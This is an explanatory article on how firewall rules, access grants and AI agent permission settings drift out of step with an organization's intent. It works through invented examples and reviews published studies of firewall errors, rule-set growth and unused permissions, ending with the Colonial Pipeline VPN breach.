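# How machine-enforced rules go out of date as organizations change

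## What does it mean for a rule set to go out of date?

A rule set is the collection of rules a machine applies to decide what to allow, refuse or require. On a company network, a firewall applies rules about which computers may connect to which, and a file server applies rules about who may open which folder. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as editing files or issuing refunds, and it works under rules about which of those actions it may take.

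Organizations write these rules for a purpose, such as keeping salaries private or letting a supplier see orders. The intent of a rule set is what the organization now wants the rules to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. Intent changes over time, and so do the facts the rules depend on, as people leave, technicians replace servers and contracts run out, but the rules stay in force. A rule is outdated if it once matched intent but no longer does because the organization or its surroundings changed.

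### How machines apply rules

A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks network traffic according to a list of rules. Data crosses a network in packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and destination. A simple rule names a source, a destination and an action, either "allow" or "deny". According to the 2009 *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* from NIST, the US standards institute, many firewalls check traffic against their rules in order until one matches, but some check all the "deny" rules before the "allow" rules.

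Cisco's *IP Access List Entry Sequence Numbering*, a manual for network routers, describes the sequential method. The software compares a packet with each entry in order until one matches, then permits or denies the packet and skips the rest of the list. If no entry matches, it drops the packet, because every list ends with an unwritten "deny".

The same entries can therefore pass a packet or block it, depending on their order. In Cisco's system, a new entry goes to the end of the list unless the administrator gives it a number, and in earlier versions it always went there. If an entry added at the end conflicts with an older one over the same packet, the older one applies, so an administrator can add a correct rule and see no change.

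Firewall rules mostly concern machines and addresses, while an access grant records that a person, program or agent may use a resource. For example, a clerk may be allowed to open the salary folder, or a backup program to read every disk. In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define granting and revoking as separate acts. Their definition includes no expiry, so a grant lasts until somebody revokes it. They also set out the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program should hold only the permissions its present task needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Because the principle refers to the present task, a grant that met it in March can breach it in April if the clerk moves to another department and nobody changes the grant.

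AI agents are a less clear-cut case, because enforced permissions and written instructions bind them at the same time. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, lets users write permission rules that allow an action, deny it, or make the program ask a person first. The program checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. If one rule denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, a rule allowing a single harmless command for that service therefore has no effect. The program surrounding the language model enforces these rules, not the model itself, but the rules match the text of a command and can miss the same command written another way.

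The written instructions sit in a rule file, a text file that the agent reads before it works. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the contents of one such file, CLAUDE.md, as context that the model tries to follow, with no guarantee of strict compliance. If two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar division. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, which limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network. An approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. Its written instructions are in AGENTS.md files. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* says that Codex joins them into one prompt, in which later text overrides earlier text.

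Systems differ in how they resolve a conflict between an old rule and a new one. Software applies an outdated permission exactly as written, but the effect of an outdated instruction depends on how the model interprets it alongside the rest of the prompt.

### Wrong when written, or wrong later

Some bad rules were wrong from the start rather than outdated. For example, an administrator may type the wrong address, or allow all traffic when the company wanted only email. A test can catch such mistakes before the rule goes live. NIST recommends checking that the firewall passes the traffic the policy allows and blocks everything else.

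An outdated rule was correct when it was tested, but a later change elsewhere in the organization, perhaps to its staff or servers, made it wrong. The rule set's change log has no entry for that event because nobody edited the rules, so someone who reviews only recent edits will miss it.

Determining whether an old rule was always wrong or became wrong requires knowing what its author wanted at the time, and that knowledge is often gone. NIST advises administrators to attach a comment to each rule so that others can later work out why it exists. Outsiders have even less information. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, did not know what each company wanted from its firewall and so counted violations of general security guidelines. Such a count does not separate the two kinds of wrong rule.

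### Four ways of becoming outdated

A rule set is too permissive when it allows something the organization now intends to refuse, and too strict when it refuses something the organization now intends to allow. It is also too strict when it requires a step that nobody needs any more. Change can make a rule set too permissive or too strict, and it does so in four ways.

A leftover rule is one that the machine still enforces after the reason for it has ended. For example, when Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can often answer "Yes, and don't ask again", and the program then saves a rule that covers later sessions in the same project. The permission remains after the task is done. Leftover rules can also be too strict, as when a company blocks a file-sharing service during a virus outbreak and never lifts the block.

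Rules also refer to things by labels, such as an address, an account name, a job code or a file path. If the label comes to point to nothing, or to the wrong thing, the rule contains a broken reference. NIST describes choosing which addresses to block as one of the most error-prone parts of firewall policy, because the address of an unwanted party often changes. After an attacker moves, a block on the old address no longer stops them, and it may stop an innocent party who now uses that address. According to Cisco's manual, if a command names an access list that does not exist, all packets pass, so an administrator who deletes a list but forgets the command that refers to it has removed the filter.

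Sometimes every existing rule is still right, but something new arrives that none of them covers. This gap makes the rule set too permissive if the default is to allow whatever no rule forbids, and too strict if the default is to block whatever no rule expressly permits. NIST recommends blocking network traffic by default because machines, networks, protocols and applications keep changing. A gap can also open because of a decision made elsewhere. NIST describes a network with an outer firewall at its edge and an inner one around a department, where the inner firewall's administrator assumes that the outer one already stops certain traffic. If the outer firewall's administrator later changes its policy, the department's machines face new threats even though the inner rule set has not changed.

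Finally, the organization may change its mind about what to allow. Suppose a company lets all its staff browse customer records, then decides after a complaint that only the support team should see them. Its existing grants are now too permissive. A ban on remote logins becomes too strict when a company adopts home working.

### Why people notice strict rules first

When a rule is too strict, the problem comes to light quickly because someone cannot work and complains. An unneeded permission may go unnoticed because it causes no trouble until someone uses it, and most people never try to use access they don't need. Saltzer and Schroeder made this argument in 1975 about design mistakes, not aging rules, but it applies to both because it depends only on who runs into the fault.

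Firewall logs are of limited help in finding outdated rules. NIST notes that some administrators do not log accepted connections because there are too many. Some also do not log refused connections, because constant scanning by outsiders produces too many entries, but a legitimate user whom the firewall has refused can still call to report the problem.

If people mainly repair the faults they hear about, a neglected rule set should tend to become more permissive as it ages. However, a rule that blocks a yearly tax filing or an emergency login can be too strict for months before anyone finds out. Blocked employees may work around the rule without reporting it, and blocked customers may go elsewhere.

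### An invented example: five rules and three changes

The following company and its firewall are invented. The firewall sits between the company's servers and their users. It checks its rules from the top and applies the first one that matches. An "x" in an address stands for any number.

| Rule | From | To | Action | Reason when written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts department (10.1.2.x) | Payroll server (10.9.0.20) | Allow | Accounts runs the payroll |
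| 2 | Anyone | Payroll server (10.9.0.20) | Deny | Salaries are confidential |
| 3 | Partner company (198.51.100.x) | Order database (10.9.0.30) | Allow | The partner ships the orders |
| 4 | Head office (10.1.x.x) | All servers (10.9.0.x) | Allow | Staff need the servers |
| 5 | Anyone | Anything | Deny | Default |

On the first day, all five rules match intent. When an engineer at head office tries to open the payroll server, the request does not match rule 1 but does match rule 2, which blocks it. Rule 4 would have allowed the request, but the firewall never reaches that rule. If rules 2 and 4 swapped places, everyone at head office could connect to the payroll server.

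The company then hands its payroll to an outside firm and switches the server off. Rules 1 and 2 are now leftover rules, harmless for now because no machine uses the address in them. Some months later a technician sets up a test machine for the engineers and gives it the free address, 10.9.0.20. Both rules now refer to the wrong machine. Rule 1 is too permissive because it lets the accounts department connect to the test machine, which nobody intended. Rule 2 is too strict because it keeps out the engineers. The engineers report the problem within the hour, but the accounts clerks report nothing because they have never heard of the test machine. The obvious repair is to delete rule 2, but rule 4 would then admit everyone at head office, not just the engineers. Suppose the technician puts off the repair.

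Next, the partner's contract ends. Rule 3 becomes a leftover rule, but its references are intact because the addresses still belong to the partner and the order database hasn't moved. The rule is now too permissive, since the former partner's computers can still connect to the database. Whether they can read any orders depends on the access grants in the database itself, which someone also has to remember to revoke. Nobody inside the company complains, because the leftover rule doesn't make them worse off. If the partner later gives up its addresses and another business takes them over, rule 3 will also contain a broken reference and will let that business's computers connect to the database.

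The third change is a new office, whose forty employees have addresses of the form 10.2.x.x. No "allow" rule covers them, so the firewall applies rule 5 and blocks their attempts to reach the order database. Rule 5 is still right, because the company wants to block whatever it has not approved. Rule 4 is out of date because it was written when the entire staff worked at head office. It is now too strict, and employees at the new office complain on the first morning. To end the complaints, a technician in a hurry might widen rule 4 to every address that begins with 10. That would also admit any network the company later sets up in that range, including one for visitors.

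Four of the five rules no longer match intent, even though the list has not changed since it passed its tests on the first day. A change of intent could also make rule 4 too permissive. Suppose a large customer insists that only the sales team may see its orders, and the company agrees. Rule 4 lets all of head office connect to the order database, so it would now allow too much access there while remaining too strict for the new branch. An inventory of servers, contracts and offices would help someone trace the earlier faults, but it would not reveal this one, because the only change was a promise to a customer.

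## How fast do firewall rule sets grow, and how many errors do they hold?

The invented company had five firewall rules, while the 37 real firewalls that Wool examined for *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* had 144 on average, and the largest had 2,671. Companies keep their rule sets private, so outsiders can rarely study them. Most of the public evidence comes from two samples that Wool collected between 2000 and 2005, and from the change records of a few large networks, chiefly at two American universities. Wool's samples show how many errors a firewall holds at one moment, and the change records show how fast rule sets grow. Neither source records whether a rule still matches what its owner wants.

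### Errors in 37 firewalls

Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, gathered the first sample in 2000 and 2001. All 37 firewalls in it ran FireWall-1, made by the company Check Point. Their owners included research labs, universities, and telecommunications, energy, financial and healthcare firms.

Wool looked for 12 configurations that break widely accepted security guidelines. These included letting in every kind of traffic from outside, letting administrators log in to the firewall over an unencrypted connection, and letting more than five machines manage the firewall. Wool admits that the five-machine threshold is somewhat subjective.

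Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls both had an inbound rule that allowed every kind of traffic and accepted insecure logins. Only one firewall had just one error.

To find out whether bigger rule sets were worse, Wool needed a measure of size. The number of rules alone would not do, because one FireWall-1 rule can refer to many "objects", which are named machines or groups of addresses. Each rule also applies to traffic between any two of the firewall's interfaces, the points where it connects to a network. Wool therefore defined rule-set complexity, RC, as:

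RC = rules + objects + interfaces × (interfaces − 1) / 2

The last term counts the pairs of interfaces. A firewall with roughly the sample's average figures (144 rules, 968 objects and four interfaces) scores 144 + 968 + 6 = 1,118. Wool then fitted a line to the 37 results:

errors ≈ ln(RC) + 1.5

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(1,118) is about 7.0, the formula predicts 8.5 of the 12 errors. Doubling the complexity adds only about 0.7 of an error.

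The prediction is rough. At a score of 1,118, Wool's lines one standard deviation above and below the fit lie at about 12 and 5 errors, a gap of more than half the scale. A small rule set did not guarantee few errors either. Every firewall with three errors or fewer scored below 100, but so did two with at least six.

### A larger sample from two manufacturers

The first sample was small and covered only Check Point firewalls, and eight of the 12 errors could occur only on that product. Wool addressed these limits with a second sample of 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's PIX firewalls. The results appeared in a 2009 technical report, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, and then in a journal article, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010).

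This time Wool checked for 36 kinds of error that could occur on either product. Of these, 21 concern inbound traffic, nine concern outbound traffic and five concern traffic between internal networks. The remaining kind is a rule that allows any traffic to any destination.

Wool had to guess at intent to identify some of the errors. Web traffic has to reach a company's web servers, for example, but Wool did not know which machines those were. He therefore counted an error if outsiders could send web traffic to more than 256 addresses, because hardly any network has that many web servers.

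| Error | Share of the 84 firewalls |
|---|---|
| More than 256 internal addresses can send email straight to the internet | Over 80% |
| Staff can use peer-to-peer file-sharing programs | Over 60% |
| Some rule allows any traffic to any destination | Over 60% |
| Outsiders can reach more than 256 addresses by email, file transfer or name lookup (each counted separately) | Over 45% |
| Outsiders can reach Microsoft's file- and printer-sharing services | 42% |

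The most common error, letting computers send email directly, is also one of the more debatable. Wool notes that a small company without its own mail server may be right to allow it.

The old complexity score did not work for Cisco's product, which keeps a separate list for each interface and has no database of objects. Wool replaced it with a score called firewall complexity, FC, which has one formula for each manufacturer:

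Check Point: FC = rules × interfaces + objects

Cisco PIX: FC = lines in the configuration file − 50

Wool subtracts 50 because even the smallest Cisco file has a few dozen standard lines that have little to do with filtering. In the Check Point formula, Wool multiplies rules by interfaces because anyone converting a Check Point list to Cisco's format would have to copy it to every interface. The fitted line for the whole sample was:

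errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(FC) − 10

A Check Point firewall with the sample's median figures (79 rules, four interfaces and 572 objects) scores 79 × 4 + 572 = 888. The formula predicts 13.6 errors for that score, and the actual median for Check Point firewalls was 14. The fit is worse for Cisco firewalls. Their median file had 365 lines, which gives a score of 315 and a prediction of 10 errors, but the actual median was 6. Wool found that Cisco firewalls had about five fewer errors than Check Point firewalls of similar complexity. This advantage disappeared among the largest Cisco firewalls, but the sample contained only five of those.

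### Do bigger rule sets have worse rules?

In both samples, more complex rule sets had more kinds of error. Wool concludes that complex rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage, and advises companies to give a new network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one.

Part of the correlation could arise because a longer list has more chances to include each kind of error, even if administrators are equally skilled and careful. Wool counted each kind once per firewall, however many rules contained it. If every rule had a 1% chance of containing a particular error, a list of 30 rules would have a 26% chance of including that error at least once, and a list of 300 would have a 95% chance. The data therefore don't show that administrators of long lists make more mistakes per rule.

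This may not matter much for security. Wool argues that the number of bad rules indicates how much work repairs will take, but that one exploitable rule is enough for an attacker. It matters more for the question of aging, because if errors simply accumulate with the number of rules, a rule set could get worse as it grows without any existing rule going out of date.

### Did newer software help?

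The first sample suggested that newer versions of Check Point's FireWall-1 led to fewer errors. In version 4.1, Check Point switched off three very broad built-in permissions by default and introduced a setup wizard that added two protective rules. Together these changes could have prevented five of the 12 errors. The average fell from 9.63 errors in older versions to 7.17 in newer ones, a drop of about half that number.

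Wool thought the better defaults most likely helped only people who set up a new firewall or wrote a new policy from scratch, because anyone who upgraded an existing rule set carried the old settings over to the new software. This is the closest evidence in Wool's data for an effect of age, although these settings were arguably wrong from the start rather than outdated. Another hint is in the 2004 article, where firewalls on Sun computers, the most expensive of the three platforms, tended to have more errors. Wool suspected that these firewalls had longer histories and more administrators, but the sample included no data on either.

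In the second sample, newer versions no longer showed a benefit for either manufacturer. The two results are consistent because eight of the original 12 errors depended on general settings whose defaults Check Point had improved, whereas all 36 errors on the new list depend on rules that administrators write themselves. The way firewalls apply those rules had not changed between versions.

### Who was in the samples

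Neither sample was random. The organizations in the first had paid for an outside audit of their firewalls, and those in the second had used the AlgoSec Firewall Analyzer, a program that checks rule sets. Wool acknowledges that some of the customers apparently felt their rule sets had become too complex to manage without better software. The samples may therefore contain more large, badly configured firewalls than a random draw would. Wool also had a commercial interest in the conclusion that firewalls need checking, because he co-founded AlgoSec, which sells the program, and was its chief technology officer.

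Wool defends the findings by noting that they match the experience of colleagues in the industry. Computer worms such as Blaster also spread widely in those years, although a well-configured firewall could easily have blocked them. This is good evidence that bad configurations were common, but it doesn't confirm the percentages. The counts could also be too low, because a rule can follow every general guideline and still allow traffic that its owner wants to block.

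### Five years of changes at two universities

In *The Evolution of Network Configuration*, Kim, Benson and colleagues (2011) studied five years of configuration files from Georgia Tech and the University of Wisconsin. The files came from firewalls, routers (which pass traffic between networks) and switches (which connect machines within a network). The researchers compared each saved version with the one before and counted the lines that operators had added, deleted or modified.

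| Devices | Lines added | Lines deleted | Lines added per line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, 365 firewalls | 249,595 | 118,571 | 2.1 |
| Wisconsin, 325 firewalls | 193,499 | 73,827 | 2.6 |
| Georgia Tech, 16 routers | 31,178 | 27,064 | 1.2 |
| Wisconsin, 53 routers | 79,202 | 38,288 | 2.1 |
| Georgia Tech, 716 switches | 216,958 | 20,185 | 10.7 |
| Wisconsin, 1,246 switches | 1,608,512 | 213,910 | 7.5 |

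Additions outnumbered deletions on every type of device. On the firewalls, operators added between two and three lines for each one they deleted, a net gain of 131,024 lines at Georgia Tech and 119,672 at Wisconsin. Most of these changes were to access-control lines, which set out who may connect to what. At Georgia Tech, the number of access-control lines on firewalls grew about sixfold over the five years. If growth was steady, that would be about 43% a year, which doubles the total roughly every two years.

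Georgia Tech's operators also deleted firewall lines often, removing almost one for every two they added. Switch configurations gained many more lines for each one removed, but that growth was mostly harmless, because the universities kept installing new switches, each with its own configuration.

New devices account for some of the firewall growth too, but Kim and colleagues don't calculate how much. Wisconsin began deploying firewalls in January 2006 and had added around 260 by April 2010, so much of its increase must come from rules on firewalls that didn't exist at the start. The researchers list several causes of change at both universities, including network expansion, new policies and new features, but don't rank them.

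How the universities organize their firewalls also affects the totals. Georgia Tech gives each department or residence network its own virtual firewall, a separate rule set on shared equipment. Changes to the virtual firewalls also appear in the files of the physical firewalls near the network's edge, so the study may count some changes twice. This would inflate the totals more than the ratios, since it affects both additions and deletions. Around July 2007, Georgia Tech moved many access lists to new machines and removed them from the old ones several days later. Such a move adds and deletes lines even if no rule changes.

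The study also reports that Georgia Tech removed several subnets (sections of its network) around January 2008, which made hundreds of access-control lines on its routers obsolete. Operators deleted hundreds of those lines from several core routers in a major clean-up at about that time, but the study doesn't say how long any of them had been obsolete. At both universities, operators often changed a router's connections and its access lists together, because adding or removing a network often means updating the lists that refer to it.

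The study covered two campuses, and several of the conference's reviewers doubted, in comments published with the paper, that the findings would apply elsewhere. The researchers replied that they had written a case study and did not claim to describe a typical network.

### Other change records

Plonka and Tack, in *An Analysis of Network Configuration Artifacts*, examined a campus network and a regional service provider. Operators added 319,426 lines to the campus firewall files over the period, but the files grew by only 120,147 lines because operators removed or replaced the other 62%. At the service provider, the equivalent figure was 52%.

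This evidence is only partly independent, because Plonka and Tack worked at the University of Wisconsin and their unnamed campus network may well be the one that Kim and colleagues studied. They also warn that line counts are a poor measure of complexity or effort. The device produces many standard lines and determines the layout of the file, so one decision by an operator can take up one line or many.

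In *Longitudinal Analysis of Network Complexity*, a student paper from the same university, Panahi (2010) compared 52 monthly snapshots of the Wisconsin campus network. The average configuration file generally got longer, except when new devices with short files pulled the average down. Panahi suggests that files grow because operators usually add new entries without deleting unused ones, and mentions earlier work that found some access lists were not in use, but doesn't test this explanation.

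Panahi also describes how rule sets could grow for good reasons. Departments may all start with the same policy and later ask for rules that suit their own needs. The number of distinct device configurations on the campus increased over the period, but the average number of cross-references between parts of the configuration fell, which should have made changes easier. A single score such as Wool's would not show that a network had become more complicated in one respect and simpler in another.

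### Shadowed, redundant and conflicting rules

Another way to judge a rule set is to look for rules that interfere with one another. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) gives the standard definitions, which assume that a firewall applies the first rule that matches a packet. The examples below use the invented company's machines and list rules in the order the firewall checks them.

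| Fault | First rule | Second rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowed | Allow partner to order database | Deny partner to order database | The second rule never takes effect |
| Redundant | Allow accounts to payroll server | Allow head office to payroll server | Deleting the first rule changes nothing |
| Conflicting | Deny anyone to payroll server | Allow head office to all servers | The order decides whether head office can reach the payroll server |

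A rule is shadowed if earlier rules with a different action match all of its traffic. This could easily happen when a partner's contract ends and a technician adds a "deny" rule at the bottom of the list but leaves the old "allow" rule in place.

A rule is redundant if the firewall would treat all traffic the same way without it. In the example, the first rule is redundant because the accounts department is part of head office, which the second rule already covers. Redundancy can matter when policy changes. If the company decides that accounts should no longer reach the payroll server and deletes the first rule, the second still lets the department through.

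A rule's redundancy can also depend on the rules between it and the other rule. Suppose the first rule in a list allows the accounts department to reach the payroll server, the second denies everyone access to that server, and the third allows head office to reach all servers. The first rule looks like a narrower copy of the third, but it is necessary because the second would otherwise block the accounts department. If someone deletes the second rule, the first becomes redundant.

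Two rules conflict if they have different actions and some traffic matches both. Al-Shaer and colleagues call the type in the table "correlated", meaning that each rule also matches traffic the other does not. A conflict may be deliberate, since administrators often put a narrow exception above a broad rule, such as "allow accounts" above "deny anyone". The researchers give only a warning for such pairs.

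They also define an irrelevant rule as one that can't match any traffic because the path between its source and destination doesn't pass through the firewall. This is the fault most likely to result from change. If the company moves its order database to a building where traffic to it no longer passes through the firewall, a rule about that database can stay in the list without filtering anything.

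All of these faults can occur in new rules, before the organization has had time to change. Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for a single firewall from a given security policy, which took about 40 rules on average. The researchers' analysis program found faults amounting to about 8% of the rules from experts, 13% from administrators with intermediate experience and 27% from beginners. In a second exercise with three firewalls, the figures were 18%, 26% and 39%.

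*Detecting and Resolving Firewall Policy Anomalies* (Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni, 2012) measured redundancy in rule sets from working networks, mostly on campuses and some at major internet providers. On average, 6.5% of the rules were redundant. An older method that compared only two rules at a time found 3.8%, so the measured rate depends partly on how thorough the method is.

### Does growth mean that rules are outdated?

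The growth of a rule set doesn't show how many of its rules are outdated. If a company installs 100 new servers and writes a correct rule for each, it adds 100 rules, none of them outdated. If a company replaces all its servers over five years and nobody touches the firewall, the rule set doesn't grow, but most of its rules may be wrong. A ratio of two or three additions per deletion is compatible with either a growing network or a neglected one.

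Wool's second formula can't be used to estimate how many kinds of error Georgia Tech's firewalls acquired in five years. It predicts about six more kinds of error for a sixfold increase in complexity, but Wool compared different firewalls at one time and did not follow any of them as it grew. Georgia Tech's sixfold increase is also a total for all its firewalls, while the formula applies to one firewall at a time. Much of the growth could have gone into new, small rule sets, which Wool recommends.

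Counts of shadowed, redundant and conflicting rules don't show how many rules are out of date, because they come from comparing the rules with each other. Four of the invented company's five rules went out of date without any change to the list, so a program that looked for these three faults would have given the same result before and after. Only a search for irrelevant rules takes the surrounding network into account, and it requires an up-to-date map of that network.

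A direct measurement would need to establish when and why someone wrote each rule, and whether the organization still wants it. Change records usually give the date and the author, but often not the reason. In the campus network that Plonka and Tack studied, the second most common comment on a change was the keyboard filler "asdf". All 584 came from one person, who was using a web form that required an entry. At the service provider, nearly 6% of the comments were blank.

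A limited search found no public firewall measurements published between 2020 and 2026 that are comparable to those of Wool or Kim and colleagues. The percentages above describe firewalls from about two decades ago, before much of today's cloud computing existed.

The nearest recent figure is for rules that raise an alert when traffic looks suspicious, rather than for firewall rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examines a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks using about 290,000 such rules. The centre treated about 9,000 of them as background information. Of the remaining 281,000 or so, only 791 (about 0.3%) raised an alert during the study period. This is weak evidence that the other rules are outdated, because a rule for a rare attack raises no alert until someone attempts that attack.

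## How much access do people and programs keep after they stop needing it?

There are few published counts of access grants that are no longer needed, although grants should be easier to check than firewall rules. A grant names a person or a program, and an employer usually knows when someone has changed jobs or left. Anyone with a list of grants and an up-to-date list of jobs could count the grants that are no longer needed. Most of the available figures instead cover permissions that nobody used for a few months, or that a program's code has no use for, and many of those permissions were never needed.

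### One employee, three jobs

New employees can't work without access, so someone requests it in their first week. When they move to another department, their new manager requests whatever access the new job requires, on top of what they already have.

Suppose Nadia joins a company as a payments clerk and gets the 12 permissions the job needs. Two years later she moves to purchasing, which needs 15. She already has five of them, so the IT department adds the other ten. Her third job, in budget planning, needs only ten permissions, and she already has four of those. Her new manager isn't sure what the job requires and asks IT to give her every permission that a colleague on the team has. The colleague has 24. Ten are for the job, and the other 14 are left over from his earlier jobs and are all new to Nadia.

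| Nadia's post | Needed | Held | Left over from her earlier posts | Never needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments clerk | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Purchasing | 15 | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Budget planning | 10 | 42 | 18 | 14 |

Nadia now needs 10 of her 42 permissions, or 24%. The 18 from her earlier posts are leftover grants. The 14 she got from her colleague were leftover grants on his account, but she never needed them, so they were wrong on hers from the start.

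People can also accumulate access without changing jobs. After a merger team disbands, for example, its members may still be able to open the merger files.

Accounts that belong to programs are harder to track. While Nadia was in purchasing, she set up a program that copies the day's orders into a spreadsheet every night, using its own account with permission to read the order database. After she moves, nobody opens the spreadsheet, but the program keeps running. No manager is responsible for the account, and no resignation or retirement will prompt the personnel office to ask for its closure. A search for unused permissions would miss it too, because the program uses its permission every night.

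### What the Dartmouth researchers found in banks

*Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, a 2007 field study by Sinclair, Smith and colleagues at Dartmouth College, found that copying a coworker's permissions was a common shortcut at large investment banks. The researchers visited retail and investment banks several times, interviewed IT professionals at large Wall Street firms, and spent three weeks inside the security group of one investment bank. New or transferred employees there faced thousands of applications, each with its own permissions, and often asked for the same access as whoever in the department had the most.

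The researchers' contacts described cases in which 50% to 90% of the people with access to a particular data store also still had access to information they no longer needed. The contacts chose which cases to mention, and these were probably among the worse ones, so the range isn't an estimate for banks in general.

A firmer number comes from the investment bank's own review of its grants, in which most employees lost between 30% and 50% of their active permissions. That range still overstates the surplus, because some employees gave up permissions they turned out to need. Some had not recognized the description of a program they used every day, and others didn't know that one application depended on access to another.

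Some surplus permissions are dangerous only when combined with others. Sinclair and colleagues call permissions a "toxic combination" if together they let someone break the law or the firm's rules. Their example is an accounts clerk who is promoted but keeps the right to write checks to help out at busy times. If the new job includes the power to edit or delete the records of those checks, the clerk can steal money and hide the theft.

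The study also appears to be the source of a figure in Schneier's *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?*. Schneier wrote that one business group of 3,000 people made 1,000 role changes in just three months, and credited the finding to Eric Johnson, a member of the Dartmouth team. In the original paper, the group went through 1,000 "changes to organizational structure" over "a few months". Such a change might be a new reporting line or a merged team, and may not affect the access anyone needs, so the figure doesn't show that a third of the group changed jobs. The paper does report job changes in another group, where 158 people moved to new positions within a few weeks, but it doesn't give that group's size.

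Schneier also says Johnson estimates that 50% to 90% of employees in large organizations have too much access, a much broader claim than the paper's. Johnson may have had newer results by the time Schneier wrote, but the 2007 study supports only the narrower versions.

Organizations can attach permissions to roles, such as clerk, instead of to individual people. Nadia would then lose the clerk's permissions on the day she stopped being a clerk, but the organization may need thousands of roles and has to keep them up to date. A very large retail bank spent two years on this and ended up with 11,000 roles to control nearly 22,000 applications. A team at another firm estimated that it would need more roles than it had employees. Roles also go out of date as jobs and applications change, and Sinclair and colleagues expected them to change often in an investment bank.

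### How many permissions go unused?

The best recent academic data cover programs, not people. In *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined 789 public applications from the code-sharing site GitHub. The applications were written for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand, and each came with a list of the permissions its developers had granted it. The researchers built a tool that finds every call to an Amazon service in the code, looks up the permission each call requires, and compares the required permissions with the granted ones.

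The median number of permissions granted was nine, and the median number needed was one. Of the applications, 47.7% had more permissions than they needed. In one of them, a program for managing tasks, five functions shared a database table. Each function had six permissions and needed one. An attacker who took control of the function that lists the tasks could also have deleted them.

Some applications had far more than nine permissions, because a developer can use a wildcard to grant a whole group of them at once. For example, "s3:*" covers all 106 actions in Amazon's file-storage service. Almost a quarter of the applications had at least one wildcard.

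Much of this surplus may have existed from the start. The tool compares the current permissions with the current code, so it can't detect whether an earlier version of the program needed more. Yeboah-Duako and Datta do describe one way such grants become outdated. Cloud providers sometimes split a broad permission into narrower ones, and a grant that was as narrow as possible when someone wrote it is then broader than necessary.

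The recent figures for people come from companies that sell access-control products. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with the data-security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of the permissions. Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercised it even once, so someone who can read a thousand documents and opens one has used the permission to read.

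The headline figure in Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) mostly reflects accounts that people never opened. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. Multiplying these figures gives less than 1% of permissions used, not the 4% implied by the title, so they presumably come from different kinds of average. The 17% figure is a better measure of how well permissions match people's work.

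Ninety days is also too short to capture work that people do once a year, such as closing the annual accounts. The sample could bias the result in the other direction. Oso acknowledges that the companies in it already invest in tools to manage access, and other companies may have more unused access. Both firms benefit from a high figure, which they use to argue that businesses need new controls before AI agents inherit their employees' permissions.

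Older reports from Microsoft, which also sells security software, show a similar pattern in cloud systems. Using risk assessments at more than 150 organizations, Microsoft (2021) found that over 90% of accounts used less than 5% of their permissions. A later edition, Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, reported that 1% of permissions were in use and classed more than 80% of the accounts belonging to programs, services and virtual machines as inactive.

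None of these surveys separates leftover grants from grants that were too broad to begin with. If Nadia used all ten of her needed permissions within 90 days, a survey like Oso's would record the other 32, or 76% of her access, as unused, although only 18 of them are leftovers.

### How old are the keys?

Programs often log in to cloud services with an access key, a string of characters that serves as a password until someone disables it. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) tracks the age of these keys at thousands of customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software. Among Amazon cloud users with at least one working key, the share with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. The equivalent share for Google's cloud rose from about 17% to 29%. For applications registered with Entra, Microsoft's login system, it fell from a peak of about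 17% in 2024 to about 13%.

An old key may still be needed. For example, a backup program may have used the same key every night since 2022, although keeping a key that long is risky because someone could have copied it. Datadog describes long-lived keys as "unused" as well as old, but these percentages measure only age.

The increase doesn't prove that organizations have become more careless either. Many are replacing permanent keys with temporary logins. In 2026, 63% of the organizations in Datadog's data relied entirely on single sign-on for staff access to Amazon's management console, up from 55% in 2024. If programs are also moving to temporary logins, organizations will create fewer new keys, and old keys will make up a larger share of the total even if their number stays the same. The figures do show that many keys still exist years after they were created.

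### Break-ins through leftover access

Surveys of breaches rarely list leftover access as a separate cause. In a 2025 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 27% of organizations that had suffered a cloud breach blamed "weak identity hygiene". That category includes unused credentials and accounts without owners, but also accounts without a second login step. Individual cases are more informative if someone with direct knowledge has confirmed that the access was no longer needed.

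Colonial Pipeline meets this test. The company transports almost half of the fuel that the US East Coast consumes. On April 29, 2021, an attacker entered its network through a virtual private network (VPN), which lets employees connect from elsewhere. The attacker had an employee's username and password and used an old VPN profile that did not require a one-time passcode, according to the investigator Carmakal's *Prepared Statement* (2021) to Congress. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), Colonial's chief executive said the company believed that this profile "was not intended to be in use". Carmakal also told a reporter, in an interview that Governing published, that the account was no longer in use but still gave access to the network.

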